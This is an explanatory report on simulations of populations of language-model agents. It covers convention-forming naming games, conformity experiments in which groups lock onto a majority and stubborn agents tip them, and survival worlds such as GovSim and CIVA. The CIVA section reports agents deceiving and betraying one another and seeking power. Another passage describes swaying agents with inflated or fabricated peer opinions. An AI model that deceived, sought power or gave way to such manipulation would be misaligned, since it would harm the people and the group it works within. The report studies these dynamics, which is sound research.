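# Simulating populations of language models to study social and alignment dynamics

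## What is a simulation of a population of language models?

A simulation of a population of language models is a computer experiment in which several AI agents share a setting and respond to each other over many steps, while researchers record what the group does. A language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a program that takes in text and produces more text. An agent is a language model that software runs in a loop, with instructions, a memory and a set of actions it can take. The population is all the agents that interact in one simulation, which may be copies of one model or a mixture of models. A run is one complete execution of the simulation.

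Researchers have used such populations to study how gossip spreads through an imaginary town, whether groups settle on shared conventions, and whether competing sellers divide up a market. These simulations matter to AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend, because developers mostly test models individually, and a group of models can do things that none of its members does alone.

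### One turn of the loop

Each pass through an agent's loop has four steps: observe, retrieve, decide and act. First, software writes a description of what the agent can currently see into the model's input. Next, software selects the stored records relevant to the situation, since the full history may not fit into the input and can distract the model if it does. The model then reads the instructions, the observation and the retrieved records, and writes what the agent does next. Finally, software passes that text to the environment.

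The environment is the part of the program that stores the state of the shared world (who is where, who owns what, what time it is) and updates it when agents act. It can be ordinary code, another language model, or both. Agents communicate through a channel, such as a conversation between two nearby agents, a public message board or a round of written recommendations. A log records the observations, messages, actions and state changes as the raw data of the experiment.

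*Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023) describes an exchange between two agents in a simulated town. At 4:56 pm game time, the town's server finds Eddy Lin, a music student, within visual range of his father John, and writes into John's memory that John saw Eddy taking a short walk. Software then queries John's memory for his relationship with Eddy and for what Eddy is doing, and the model summarizes the results: Eddy is his son, has been composing a piece for a class, and likes to walk in the garden when he thinks about music. The software next gives the model a paragraph on John's character, the time, the observation and this summary, and asks whether John should react. The model outputs that John could ask Eddy about the composition. The software revises John's plan from that minute on, and another call to the model produces his opening line, a friendly question about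 how the piece is coming along.

The Eddy agent receives that line as a new observation. The same steps follow with Eddy's memories of his father, and the model writes Eddy's reply, which says that the work is going well and the walks help clear his head. The conversation continues until one agent ends it.

All of these calls went to the same model, gpt-3.5-turbo. John differed from Eddy only in the text the software supplied. Verbs such as "remember" and "plan" are therefore a convenience, and Park and colleagues note in a footnote that such wording is shorthand and does not imply human-like agency.

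### From Schelling's board to the game master

Researchers simulated societies before language models existed. In *Dynamic Models of Segregation*, the economist Schelling (1971) placed two kinds of counters at random on a board of 208 squares. If fewer than half of a counter's neighbours were of its own kind, he moved it to the nearest vacant square where at least half were. When no more counters needed to move, about four-fifths to five-sixths of the average counter's neighbours were of its own kind, though the rule required only half.

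A pattern like this, which arises from interaction and isn't in any single agent's instructions, is called an emergent behaviour. Schelling's readers could see where it came from because the whole rule fits into a sentence, and anyone could repeat the exercise with pennies and nickels. A language-model agent has no such readable rule because its behaviour comes from training on a vast body of human text. An investigator mostly has to change the text the agent receives and count what it produces. These agents can do much more than Schelling's counters, such as invite each other to a party, but the investigator can't see why they do it the way Schelling's readers could.

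The party is the best-known result of *Generative Agents*, the work that set the pattern for the field in 2023. Park and colleagues put 25 agents, each with a one-paragraph biography, into a small town called Smallville. Each agent had a memory stream, a growing list of everything it had observed, in plain English with timestamps. To choose which records to show the model, the software scored each one:

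$$score = \alpha_{recency}\cdot recency + \alpha_{importance}\cdot importance + \alpha_{relevance}\cdot relevance$$

Recency decayed by a factor of 0.995 for every game hour since the memory was last retrieved. The model rated the importance of each new memory from 1 to 10, giving tidying a room a 2 and asking a crush out on a date an 8. Relevance measured how similar a memory's meaning was to the current situation, by comparing numerical representations of the two texts. The software rescaled all three scores to run from 0 to 1, and the weights $\alpha$ were all 1.

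Two more mechanisms, reflection and planning, built on the memory stream. Whenever the importance ratings of recent events added up to more than 150, which happened two or three times a day, the model read the agent's latest 100 records, generated three questions about them and wrote down general conclusions. These "reflections" were stored in memory as new records. Planning was needed because an agent that decided what to do only moment by moment would eat lunch at noon, again at half past twelve, and again at one. The model therefore first sketched the day in five to eight blocks, then broke these down into stretches of 5 to 15 minutes.

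The researchers gave one agent, Isabella, the intention to hold a Valentine's Day party, and gave another agent a crush on a neighbour. They scripted nothing else about the event. After two game days, twelve other agents had heard about the party, and five of them came. Of the seven who didn't, three cited other commitments in interviews afterwards, and the other four expressed interest but had never planned to go. The researchers used the log to confirm that no agent had made up its knowledge of the party. For every agent that claimed to know about it, they found the conversation in its memory stream where it had heard the news.

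The model used in the study is now several generations old, and simulating 25 agents for two game days cost thousands of dollars and took several days. In the formal evaluation, 100 human raters ranked the agents' interview answers by how believable they were, and the full design beat versions without reflection, planning or memory. The study did not test whether an invitation would spread at that rate in a real town.

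Concordia, a software library from Google DeepMind, turned the approach into a general tool and changed the way the environment works. Vezhnevets, Agapiou and colleagues (2023), in *Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space*, borrowed the game master from tabletop role-playing games, the player who narrates the world and rules on what happens in it. An agent in Concordia describes in ordinary English what it intends to do. The game master, which also runs on a language model, turns the intention into an event, updates the quantities that the experimenter wants to track, and sends each agent a description of whatever that agent could have noticed. If money is one of those quantities, the game master can refuse a payment larger than the agent's balance. In the paper's notation,

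$$e_t \sim p(\cdot \mid f^e(z_t), a_t)$$

where $a_t$ is the attempted action, $z_t$ the state of the world, $f^e$ a function that writes that state out as text, and $e_t$ the event. The symbol $\sim$ means that the event is a random draw from the language model's possible outputs. So, unless the experimenter adds fixed rules in code, the "physics" of such a world is itself a language model's guess at what would plausibly happen.

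Later versions made the game master as configurable as any agent. Vezhnevets, Matyas and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Actor Generative Artificial Intelligence as a Game Engine*, describe settings in which agents act simultaneously (as in a market where everyone bids at once), in sequence (as in a conversation) or at any time (as on social media). Li and Tao (2026), in *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation*, argue that such scheduling choices, the rules of interaction and what agents know at the start can be the main cause of results that readers credit to the agents' social behaviour.

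### Stand-ins for people, or a subject of their own

People build these simulations for two purposes that are easy to confuse. One is to use models as stand-ins for human beings. The London company Artificial Societies does this commercially. According to Shaastra's *How AI agents' societies evolve* (2026), it tests messages on personas modelled on real individuals, and one project studies how investors in eight countries might react to events in West Asia. This use depends on how closely the models resemble the people they stand in for. Li and Tao's main complaint is that researchers check whether agents *sound* like people and then draw conclusions about how people would *decide*, even though a convincing transcript can come from the wrong decision process.

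The other purpose is to study populations of AI agents in their own right. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) argues that such societies are a distinct object of science, different from both collections of single agents and copies of human society. It defines a society as a large population of agents that interact over a long period under shared rules, each with real autonomy and its own objective. No existing system meets that definition, including Smallville, whose agents were too few and shared cooperative goals. These criteria seem more useful for describing what an experiment lacks than for ruling experiments out. For example, two or three agents that fix prices together would be too few to count as a society, but their behavior would still matter to a regulator.

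The same observation can be an error for one purpose and a finding for the other. Smallville's agents were too agreeable. Other agents suggested ideas for Isabella's party that did not fit her character, such as a Shakespeare reading and a professional networking event, but she rarely said no, and over time she took on their interests. Park and colleagues list this among the errors and suspect it came from instruction tuning, the training that makes a model helpful and polite. It is an error if the agents are meant to represent people, but a finding if the aim is to learn what happens when polite, helpful models talk mainly to each other.

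This second purpose matters more for alignment because companies are starting to deploy agents alongside other agents. Prasenjit Dey of Emergence AI points out in the Shaastra article that agents inside one firm may come from different makers, some of whom tested their products less carefully than others. Groups of models need separate study because good conduct in a single model does not necessarily carry over to the group.

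There is already evidence that it does not always carry over. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) formed groups of 50 agents, all running on one model. They repeatedly picked an agent at random, showed it the opinions of all the others and asked which of two positions it supported. With Google's Gemma 3 27B and a pair of positions on gender and biological sex, groups that started evenly split consistently moved to the same side. When 45 of the 50 agents started on the opposite side, almost every run ended there. The effect depended on the topic. When the choice was between renewable energy and fossil fuels, groups running the same model always returned to renewables.

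In this report, collective misalignment means a group outcome that conflicts with the values its members show when tested alone. De Marzo and colleagues use the term slightly differently, for a group that ends up on the opposite side from the one it reaches when it starts evenly split. Such an outcome need not be harmful, and their agents had no memory, no task and no stakes. Still, testing Gemma alone would not have revealed that the starting majority could decide the outcome.

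### Designed environments and open sandboxes

In a researcher-designed environment, the investigators choose the agents, the rules, the available actions and the starting conditions. *The Energy Society* is a compact example. Hansen, Tonini, Torrielli and colleagues (2026), in *The Energy Society*, gave five agents a stock of "energy" that shrinks with every word fragment they generate, and shrinks faster for larger models. Agents earn energy by answering exam questions correctly, and an agent whose stock reaches zero stops operating until another agent donates some. In each of 30 rounds, every active agent first recommends an action for everyone, then all choose independently, and the environment settles the results. (Emergence World, a larger world with town halls and a currency, belongs to the same family.)

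The design is valuable for its comparisons. Hansen and colleagues removed the discussion, the memory, or half of the available questions, one change at a time, and used the same five random seeds throughout so that each version offered the same draw of questions. They also ran each version twice, once telling agents to maximise their own energy and once the total energy of the group. These comparisons support the study's internal validity, which is the degree to which it shows that the factor it varied caused the result. If agents coordinate less when only the discussion round is removed, the discussion is the obvious explanation.

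A participant-driven sandbox gives up most of that control. It is a shared setting where people outside the research team bring in agents, instruct them or provoke them for their own purposes. One example is Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Each agent there acts on behalf of a person, called its principal, and a researcher usually cannot see what the principal told it to do. Some projects fall in between, such as AI Village, run by the non-profit AI Digest, which has 15 agents that use computers and interact with the real world. The organisers supply the agents but do not vary anything systematically, and co-founder Adam Binksmith compares the project to an ecosystem for an anthropologist to study.

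Open settings may improve external validity, the degree to which a result holds outside the setting in which it was obtained. Vezhnevets, Agapiou and colleagues consider direct comparison with measurements of the real situation the best evidence for it. They also describe a problem specific to language models: a model trained on many papers about the Prisoner's Dilemma, the textbook game about whether two suspects betray each other, may reproduce that literature when it plays. This can happen even in a simulation with internal validity, and Li and Tao warn of simulations that are "internally consistent" yet "externally misleading". The relevant outside setting depends on the purpose of the study. It is human society when models stand in for people, and the offices, markets and networks where companies deploy agents when the research is about agent populations.

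Those places differ from most simulations in their stakes, meaning the consequences of an action for people, property or the agent's own future. Stakes include both the actual consequences and what the agent believes them to be, which can differ. Hansen and colleagues stress that they use "survival" only as an analogy; an agent that runs out of energy drops out of the rounds, and nobody outside the program loses anything. Yet they instruct the agent to treat staying active as its primary motivation. Conversely, an agent with access to a live system can mistake it for a test and delete something that a person needed.

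## What do controlled games show about groups of models?

In the smallest researcher-designed environments, an agent only picks a word from a short list. These games are much simpler than a simulated town or office, so researchers can measure how a model responds in every situation the game can produce, and then calculate what a group of copies will do.

### The naming game, step by step

The naming game models how people come to share a word for something when nobody is in charge of choosing it. Researchers had already run it with very simple programs and with human volunteers. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) ran it with language models in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*. In their standard setup, 24 agents running on the same model chose names from a pool of ten letters. They repeated the experiment with four models: Meta's Llama 2 70B, Llama 3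 70B and Llama 3.1 70B, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

At each step, software picks two agents at random. Each model receives the rules, the letters in a newly shuffled order, and a record of its agent's last five interactions. The record lists the letters both players chose and the points the agent earned. Each model then names a letter without seeing the other's choice. If the letters match, both agents gain 100 points; otherwise, both lose 50.

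The instructions describe a game between "Player 1" and "Player 2" and never mention the other 22 agents. An agent earns rewards for matching its current partner, not for agreement across the group.

A version with only two letters, Q and M, is simple enough to follow by hand. Ashery and colleagues measured how often Llama 3.1 70B picked each letter for a given memory. This example follows four agents through one plausible sequence of pairings.

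In round 1 every agent's memory is empty, and the model picks M 50.8% of the time. Suppose agent 1 plays Q and its partner, agent 2, plays M, so both lose 50 points, while agents 3 and 4 both play M and gain 100.

In round 2, agent 1 meets agent 3, and agent 2 meets agent 4. Agent 1 has just failed with Q against M, so it switches to M with probability 0.951. (The published table prints 0.0951, evidently a typo, since the probabilities of choosing Q and M must add up to 1.) Agent 2 has just failed with M against Q, so it switches to Q with probability 0.995. Agents 3 and 4 have just succeeded with M, and each repeats it with probability 0.990. Almost certainly, then, agents 1 and 3 match on M, and agents 2 and 4 choose differently.

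In round 3, agent 1 meets agent 2, and agent 3 meets agent 4. The table shows the measured probability that each agent plays M in this round, and the points each would have if all four made their more likely choice.

| Agent | Round 1 (played, saw) | Round 2 (played, saw) | Probability of M in round 3 | Points after round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Q, M | M, M | 1.000 | 150 |
| 2 | M, Q | Q, M | 0.848 | 0 |
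| 3 | M, M | M, M | 0.999 | 150 |
| 4 | M, M | M, Q | 0.159 | 0 |

Three of the four agents now favour M, although no agent has any information about the group. Agents 1 and 2 will probably match on M. Agent 4 has picked up Q from its failed meeting with agent 2 and will probably clash with agent 3.

### From pairs to a convention

In the ten-letter game, populations of all four models ended up using a single letter. At first several letters were about equally popular, before one quickly took over. Every model except Llama 2, the least advanced, reached a shared convention by population round 15. (In the group's later work, a population round consists of as many pairwise meetings as there are agents.) Populations of up to 200 agents also converged, as did populations that could choose from all 26 letters.

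Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, call this result trivial because the simulation code cuts an agent's word list down to the matched word after a success, which makes that word more likely to succeed again. They also argue that the models may recognise the game from their training data.

In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) answer that the rule is a standard part of the naming game and explains only why a *pair* keeps agreeing. If each pair stuck to its first shared word, the population would stay divided, because different pairs start with different words. To reach a common convention, agents must sometimes give up a word that has worked. This seems a good answer to the charge of triviality. The experiment's other two findings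 are even harder to derive from a rule that treats all words alike.

### A bias that the first answer does not reveal

All letters are worth the same points, so each should become the convention about equally often. Ashery and colleagues found that some letters won much more often than others, and that the favourites differed between models. Individual agents' preferences explain part of this bias. For example, when agents could choose from the whole alphabet, they overwhelmingly opened with A, and the population settled on A.

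In the two-letter game, the researchers collected 10,000 opening choices from each model (5,000 from Llama 3) and found no statistically detectable preference for Q or M. Yet populations of every model favoured one of the two letters, which individual preference couldn't so easily explain. They call the favoured letter "strong" and the other "weak".

The worked example shows where this bias comes from. Agent 2 failed with M, then with Q, and went back to M with probability 0.848. An agent that fails with Q and then with M goes back to Q with probability 0.451. The two probabilities would be equal if the model treated the letters alike. The probability of playing M is 0.487 in an agent's second interaction, averaged over the four memories it can then have, and 0.563 in its third, averaged over the eight most likely memories. From then on, agents meet M more often, succeed with it more often,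 and repeat it.

"No individual bias" therefore means only that an agent with an empty memory shows no bias. The probabilities in the table describe how a single model responds to a written history, so the asymmetry already exists in one model. A tester could find it by supplying the right histories, but not by looking only at the model's first answer.

### How many agents does it take to overturn a convention?

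Ashery and colleagues then tested how stable a population's convention is. They started with agents whose memories contained only one of the two words, and introduced a committed minority of agents that always play the other word. When the minority was above a critical size, everyone adopted its word, while below that size the population ended in a mixture of the two words.

The critical size depended heavily on the model and the word. It ranged from 2% in one Llama 3 population (about one agent in 48) to 67%, a majority, in a Llama 2 population. Dislodging a strong word took a larger committed group than dislodging a weak one, and in Llama 3.1 populations agents abandoned the weak word even without any committed agents. The 2% and 67% figures aren't strictly comparable, since the Llama 3 agents remembered three interactions instead of five and had a different time limit. Still, the spread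 is wide enough to rule out a single tipping point for language models, such as the 25% that one experiment found in human groups.

*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) reports that six committed agents in a population of 24 (25%) overturned an established convention in 162 interactions. The committed agents never switched, so every failed meeting with one of them pushed an ordinary agent to change.

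### What changes when the group grows

Ashery and colleagues mostly used groups of one size. The same research group later studied the effect of group size in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026). They replaced the letters with eleven pairs of socially loaded words, such as "man" and "woman", and tested GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, Microsoft's Phi-4 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B (a Qwen model).

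Calling a language model for every move of 10,000 agents would cost too much, so the researchers recorded the probability that the model would produce each word in every possible memory state. The simulated agents drew their words from this table, which the researchers call a policy. With two words, each remembered interaction can take four forms (two possible words for the agent, two for its partner), so a memory of at most five interactions has 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,365 possible states.

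The preprint of the same paper (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) compares the shortcut with live models. For one word pair and a shorter memory, the researchers queried Phi-4 1,000 times in each of 64 memory states. The results differed significantly from the stored policy in four states, when chance alone would produce about three at the 5% level. Populations of live models also settled on each word about as often as simulated populations did.

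With 24 agents, the group's outcome could depart from the individual preference in three ways:

- *Amplification.* GPT-4o and Llama agents that leaned towards "Mexican" over "American" formed groups that chose it more often than the individual lean would suggest.
- *Creation.* Agents with no initial preference between "White" and "African" formed groups that favoured "African".
- *Reversal.* Agents that initially preferred "straight" to "gay" formed groups that settled on "gay".

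The classical naming game, played by simple programs, produces only amplification, even when the programmer gives each agent a bias. The direction of the effect also depended on the model. When choosing between "her" and "his", groups of Qwen and Phi agents settled on "her" while groups of GPT-4o and Llama agents settled on "his", although all four models started with nearly identical preferences.

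Larger groups were more predictable. GPT-4o groups choosing between "White" and "African" settled on "African" in 59.9% of runs with 3 agents, 72.0% with 10, 98.1% with 100 and 100% (to three figures) with 1,000. Chance in the first few meetings can lead a small group to settle on either word, but chance effects average out in a large group, so a slight bias shared by every agent decides the outcome.

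The group size at which chance stops mattering varied widely. Two agents were enough for Llama with "short" and "tall", but chance still played a part in groups of around 10,000 for Qwen with "Black" and "White". Llama's reversal from "straight" to "gay" appeared only in groups of six or more, so a pilot study with five agents would have missed it.

### Why large groups always end up in the same place

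Flint and colleagues explain these outcomes with a mean-field theory, a method from physics that describes a very large population by the share of its members in each state. Let $x_k$ be the fraction of agents whose memory is in state $k$. Then

$$\frac{dx_k}{dt} = \sum_{i,j} P_k(i,j)\,x_i\,x_j \;-\; x_k$$

The left side is the rate at which that fraction changes. The term $-x_k$ accounts for agents leaving state $k$, because every interaction rewrites an agent's memory. The sum over all pairs of states $i$ and $j$ accounts for agents entering state $k$. If pairs form at random, an agent in state $i$ meets one in state $j$ with probability $x_i x_j$, and $P_k(i,j)$ is the probability that the meeting moves the first agent into state $k$. The stored policies supply every $P_k(i,j)$, so nothing has to be fitted to the group's behaviour.

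A population stops changing when as many agents enter each state as leave it. This happens when every agent's memory contains only the strong word, or only the weak one. Each consensus is stable if its largest eigenvalue is negative, because small disturbances, such as a few agents using the other word, then die out. If the eigenvalue is positive, they grow.

For Llama with "straight" and "gay", the preprint by Flint and colleagues gives 0.255 for a consensus on "straight" and −0.060 for one on "gay". The positive value means that a large population can't stay on "straight", even though individual agents open with it more often. For Llama with "less" and "more", both values are positive, and large populations did stay mixed.

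In many other cases both consensuses are stable. For GPT-4o with "White" and "African", the values are −0.616 and −0.918, so a population that reached either word would keep it. The outcome then depends on where the population starts. Each consensus has a basin of attraction, the set of starting points from which a population moves towards it, and agents with empty memories start in the basin of "African". The theory thus predicts which word a very large population will reach from a given start, and the simulations show how large a real population must be before it behaves this way.

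### Groups that start on the wrong side

Agents in deployment may join a group that already has a majority view. De Marzo and colleagues tested nine models on one hundred pairs of opposing positions, from gun control and immigration to pizza and pasta. Their experiment on gender and biological sex, in which the starting majority could decide the outcome, was one case from this study. Unlike in the naming game, agents earned no points for agreeing and had no memory. They saw only a list of what every other agent currently supported.

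The study's main result is a formula for how an agent responds to that list. Call the two positions A and B, and let $N_A$ and $N_B$ be the numbers of agents that support each in a group of $N$. The collective opinion is

$$m = \frac{N_A - N_B}{N}$$

which is 1 if everyone supports A, −1 if everyone supports B, and 0 for an even split. The probability that an agent chooses A is then close to

$$P(m) = \tfrac{1}{2}\{\tanh[\beta(m+h)] + 1\}$$

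where tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. The symbol $\beta$ measures conformity. At $\beta = 0$ the agent chooses at random, and at high values a small majority is enough to sway it. The symbol $h$ measures the agent's own bias, positive if it favours A and negative if it favours B. An agent is exactly undecided when $m = -h$, so $h$ is also the size of the opposing majority that cancels its preference. De Marzo and colleagues estimated $\beta$ and $h$ separately for each model and pair, and the curve fitted almost all of them.

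Physicists use the same equation for magnets, in which each atom tends to line up with the others and with an outside field. It has a known consequence. If $\beta$ is greater than 1, a group can stay on the side it is biased against as long as

$$|h| < h_c(\beta) = \sqrt{1-\tfrac{1}{\beta}} - \tfrac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{artanh}\sqrt{1-\tfrac{1}{\beta}}$$

where artanh is the inverse of tanh. In words, conformity has to be strong and the agents' own preference weak.

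Suppose that $\beta = 2$ and $h = 0.1$, a mild preference for A. The square root is 0.707, its artanh is 0.881, and so $h_c = 0.707 - 0.441 = 0.266$. Since 0.1 is below this limit, the group can get stuck. From an even split, an agent chooses A with probability 0.60, and the group drifts towards A. But if 45 of 50 agents start on B, then $m = -0.8$, and the next agent chooses A with probability

$$P(-0.8) = \tfrac{1}{2}[\tanh(-1.4)+1] = 0.057$$

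If every agent chose with that probability, support for A would fall from 10% of the group to about 6%. The group settles with around 48 of its 50 agents on B, though each agent would lean towards A if the others were evenly divided. The group settles on B only if more than about 30 agents start there.

At a preference of $h = 0.4$, which is above the limit, the next agent chooses A with probability 0.17 when the same 45 agents are on B. Most agents still follow the majority, but A's support rises from 10% towards 17%. This makes each later choice a little more likely to be A, and the majority eventually switches to A. Gemma 3 27B showed this pattern with renewable energy and fossil fuels.

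The formula predicts that groups of Gemma 3 27B agents can get stuck on more than 60% of the opinion pairs, compared with about 60% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 30% for GPT-5 mini. To test this, De Marzo and colleagues drew 20 pairs at random for each model and started groups with 95% of the agents on the disfavoured side. The formula mostly predicted which groups stayed there and which recovered. The percentages depend on which topics the researchers chose, so they are not estimates of how often a group would get stuck on an arbitrary question.

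In all three model families where the study compared two sizes, the larger model tended to conform more, though the difference was large only for Qwen 2.5. The researchers also tested groups of 20 to 500 agents, using three models and three opinion pairs. As groups grew, conformity stayed level or rose slightly, while the agents' own bias tended to weaken. This is compatible with Flint and colleagues' finding that large groups reliably reach the strong word, because Flint's agents all began with empty memories. In both studies, a large group's outcome is predictable and depends on its starting state.

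### Temporary pressure with a lasting effect

Committed agents can have a more worrying effect in this setting, one that lasts after they are removed. De Marzo and colleagues added 35 "stubborn" agents, which always supported biological sex classification, to a group of 50 ordinary Gemma agents. The ordinary agents stayed on that side after the stubborn ones were removed. In a similar test with renewable and non-renewable energy, the group returned to renewables once the stubborn agents were gone, even when there had been 225 of them.

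The same equation predicts how many stubborn agents are needed to tip a group. For the imaginary group with $\beta = 2$ and $h = 0.1$, the tipping point is about 0.28 stubborn agents per ordinary one, so 15 would be enough to tip a group of 50 away from A. The group would stay on B after they left. Predicted and measured tipping points agreed closely on average across the models. For some opinion pairs, fewer than 10% were enough.

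An attacker might not need that many agents. Each agent responds to the opinions it sees, so a small group that posts more than everyone else could look like a majority. De Marzo and colleagues add that showing a single model a made-up list of peer opinions could produce the same response without a population. As in the naming game, much of the group's behaviour follows from how one model reacts to an input that ordinary tests leave out.

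The paper uses the term "individually aligned" loosely to describe its agents. The bias $h$ comes from choices agents made while looking at other agents' opinions, and many of the topics are political disputes or matters of taste with no agreed right answer. The result is about whether groups keep their members' preferences, good or bad. The same mechanism could keep a group of badly trained agents at a better position than they would otherwise choose.

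### How much can a two-word game prove?

These designs support firm conclusions about cause. Flint and colleagues could change the number of agents, and De Marzo and colleagues the starting split, while keeping everything else fixed, so the difference in outcome must come from the factor they varied. Both teams also shuffled what the model read, so a fixed order can't explain the results. The stored policies provide further support because their 1,365 entries determine everything an agent does in the simulation, so no unmeasured trait of the agents can be responsible for the result.

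The experiments don't explain why a model has its policy. Flint and colleagues suspect that the original training text, later alignment training and the wording of the prompt all contribute, but say that their setting can't separate them. Wording clearly has some influence. When De Marzo and colleagues tried five versions of their prompt, the S-shaped curve appeared every time, but $\beta$ and $h$ changed enough that a group might get stuck under one version and recover under another.

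A harder objection is that choosing between two labels is very different from the work companies give to agents. A deployed agent has a task, tools and often some way to check who is right. In the naming game no answer is right, and agents earn points only by agreeing. In the opinion experiment, agents have to pick a side knowing only what the others picked, so it is not surprising that they conform.

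Flint and colleagues reply that they left out context on purpose, following the tradition of minimal models in physics and social science, because a richer setting would make it hard to tell which part of the result came from group size. They also ran a version in which agents gave short written reasons for their choices and remembered their partners' reasons. Neutral agents still formed biased groups, and the bias still grew with the number of agents, but the researchers have not yet established whether reversals also occur in this version. In their paper, "misalignment" means a gap between individual preferences and the group's outcome, not a conflict with human values. They conclude that nobody should assume, without testing, that group size is irrelevant to collusion, deception or cooperation. The evidence supports this conclusion but doesn't indicate how large such effects would be in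 a real workplace.

Flint and colleagues used copies of a single model and let any agent meet any other, but researchers have started to relax these simplifications. *Who Is the Influencer?* (2026) mixed models from seven families in the naming game and found that the stronger model's convention takes over, because larger models repeat the majority word in their memory more consistently. A company that adds a single stronger model to a group could therefore shift the conventions of all the others. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) places Flint and colleagues' stored policies on networks and concludes that the pattern of connections also affects consensus and vulnerability.

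The models in these studies also had little or no chance to reason before they answered. De Marzo and colleagues switched off reasoning in Gemini and Qwen 3 and set it to the minimum in GPT-5 mini. Flint and colleagues asked for the word first and the reason afterwards, so that the language of an argument would not introduce its own bias. Asking in that order is sensible in an experiment about interaction, but deployed agents can often reason about a claim before they accept it. None of these studies measured how much of the conformity would remain if the models reasoned first.

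## What happens in simulated worlds where agents must survive together?

In the naming game, the only penalty for a failed meeting is a loss of 50 points. Other researchers build worlds where agents can run out of something they need and one agent's gain may leave less for everyone else.

### A lake that five agents can empty

GovSim, from 2024, is the standard early example. Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, gave five agents a lake with 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents decide privately how much to catch, and afterwards they discuss the results. The fish left in the lake then double, up to a limit of 100 tons:

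$$S_{t+1} = \min\{100,\; 2(S_t - C_t)\}$$

Here $S_t$ is the stock at the start of month $t$ and $C_t$ is the total catch. The group can take at most half the stock without shrinking it, so from a full lake each agent can safely catch 10 tons.

Suppose each agent takes 12 tons instead. The first month's catch of 60 tons leaves 40, which grow back to 80. The second month's catch of 60 leaves 20, which grow back to 40. In the third month the agents want 60 tons but find only 40, and they empty the lake. Each has caught 32 tons by then, whereas at 10 tons a month each would have caught 30 and could have kept fishing. A single agent can start the decline by taking 20 tons while the others take 10, since the first month's catch is also 60.

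In GovSim, the fishing stock collapses when it falls below 5 tons, which ends the fishing. A group survives if its resource lasts for 12 months. Across the fishing scenario and two similar ones about grazing and pollution, even the best model's groups survived less than 54% of the time. Piatti and colleagues attribute most failures to agents not working out how their own catch would affect the group later. Agents did better when the prompt made them consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the 54% figure is weak evidence about current systems. The diagnosis is still useful because it implies that a group can destroy the resource it depends on through poor reasoning, even if no member is especially selfish.

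### Which values keep a community alive?

*Human Values Matter* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) varies what agents care about in CIVA, a simulated factory town with 25 residents, all running on GPT-4o. Each resident starts with seven to nine units of resources, uses about one a day, and is removed from the town if it runs out.

Residents earn resources by working in one of three factories. A factory with capacity $C$ and $n$ workers produces

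$$R = \frac{C}{1+e^{-0.3(n-6)}}$$

units a day, which its workers share equally. They can also exchange messages, explore, give resources away, pay to create a new resident, propose merging two factories, or attack each other.

These numbers make it hard for the town to produce what its residents need. The factories' combined capacity is 25 units, roughly enough for 25 residents, but output always falls short of capacity. Three equally large factories with eight or nine workers each would produce only about 17 units a day in total. Merging them would raise that to 24.9, but workers have to fund the merger, and until they do, residents live off their savings or each other.

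Attacking also carries little risk, because a failed attack has no effect. The chance of success depends on how much richer the attacker is, and a resident with three more units than its target wins 95% of the time. If the attack succeeds, the attacker takes everything the target had and the target is eliminated.

Zhang and colleagues varied the agents' values using a list of ten from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, including benevolence, power, security and tradition. They added a short paragraph embracing or rejecting one of these values to an agent's prompt. The paragraph rejecting benevolence, for example, describes the agent as "focusing on your own advantage and disregarding their well-being". The researchers gave the paragraph to a quarter, half, three-quarters or all of the residents, and measured the average population over the run as a share of the starting population.

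The paper calls values that made a large difference "structurally critical". The population quickly collapsed when all agents rejected benevolence or security, and emphasising power or stimulation kept it small. Conformity had little effect. Emphasising tradition made agents cooperate more and share more evenly, but the town stayed smaller because they were slow to accept newcomers.

To study collapse, Zhang and colleagues estimated whether the town tends to grow or shrink at each population size. They found a stable high population and, below it, a tipping point from which the town tends to die out. The gap between the two is the number of residents the town can lose and still recover. It was 19.0 residents without any value paragraphs, but only 5.4 when half the agents rejected benevolence. Rejecting power also narrowed the gap, to 11.2. In the logs, agents that rejected power enforced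 equality so strictly that they had little reason to expand.

Another model, GPT-5, labelled the agents' behaviour. It read the logs three days at a time, with definitions and examples, and counted seven kinds of behaviour, including deception and power-seeking. In one case, an agent that valued power invited a second agent to join an attack on a third, then attacked the second. Deception was much more frequent when more agents valued power (a correlation of 0.87). The researchers checked 30 of GPT-5's labelled excerpts by hand and found no mistakes, though they acknowledge that GPT-5 and GPT-4o may share biases.

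Zhang and colleagues say that all this behaviour emerged without any instructions beyond the values. That seems overstated, because a paragraph telling an agent to disregard other people's well-being comes close to an instruction, especially in a town where attacking carries no penalty. The effects on the whole population are more interesting and harder to predict from the prompts. They also held up reasonably well. A model from Mistral produced similar patterns, and benevolence still helped in a town of 100 agents.

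The evidence for the tipping points is weaker. The paper says that agents who reject benevolence cause an abrupt change when they make up about a quarter of the population, but its appendix puts the abrupt changes for benevolence at about half. Each level had only three runs. The authors also warn that they designed CIVA as a stress test, where scarcity and the lack of institutions make cooperation matter more than it would in a richer or better regulated setting.

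### Generosity that costs too much

In the Energy Society, the five-agent world where generating text uses up energy, one sentence about the goal changed how agents treated each other. When Hansen and colleagues told agents to maximise their own energy, the agents never donated any in the standard version. When the goal was to maximise the group's total energy, donations made up 29% of the Gemma4-E4B agent's actions.

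Donors tried to preserve the group's earning capacity by reviving other agents, but almost all donations went to the two largest models, which used energy fastest and earned back less than half of what they used. The Gemma agent never ran out of energy under the selfish goal, but it ran out in 40% of runs under the group goal. No agent earned as much energy as it used under the group goal.

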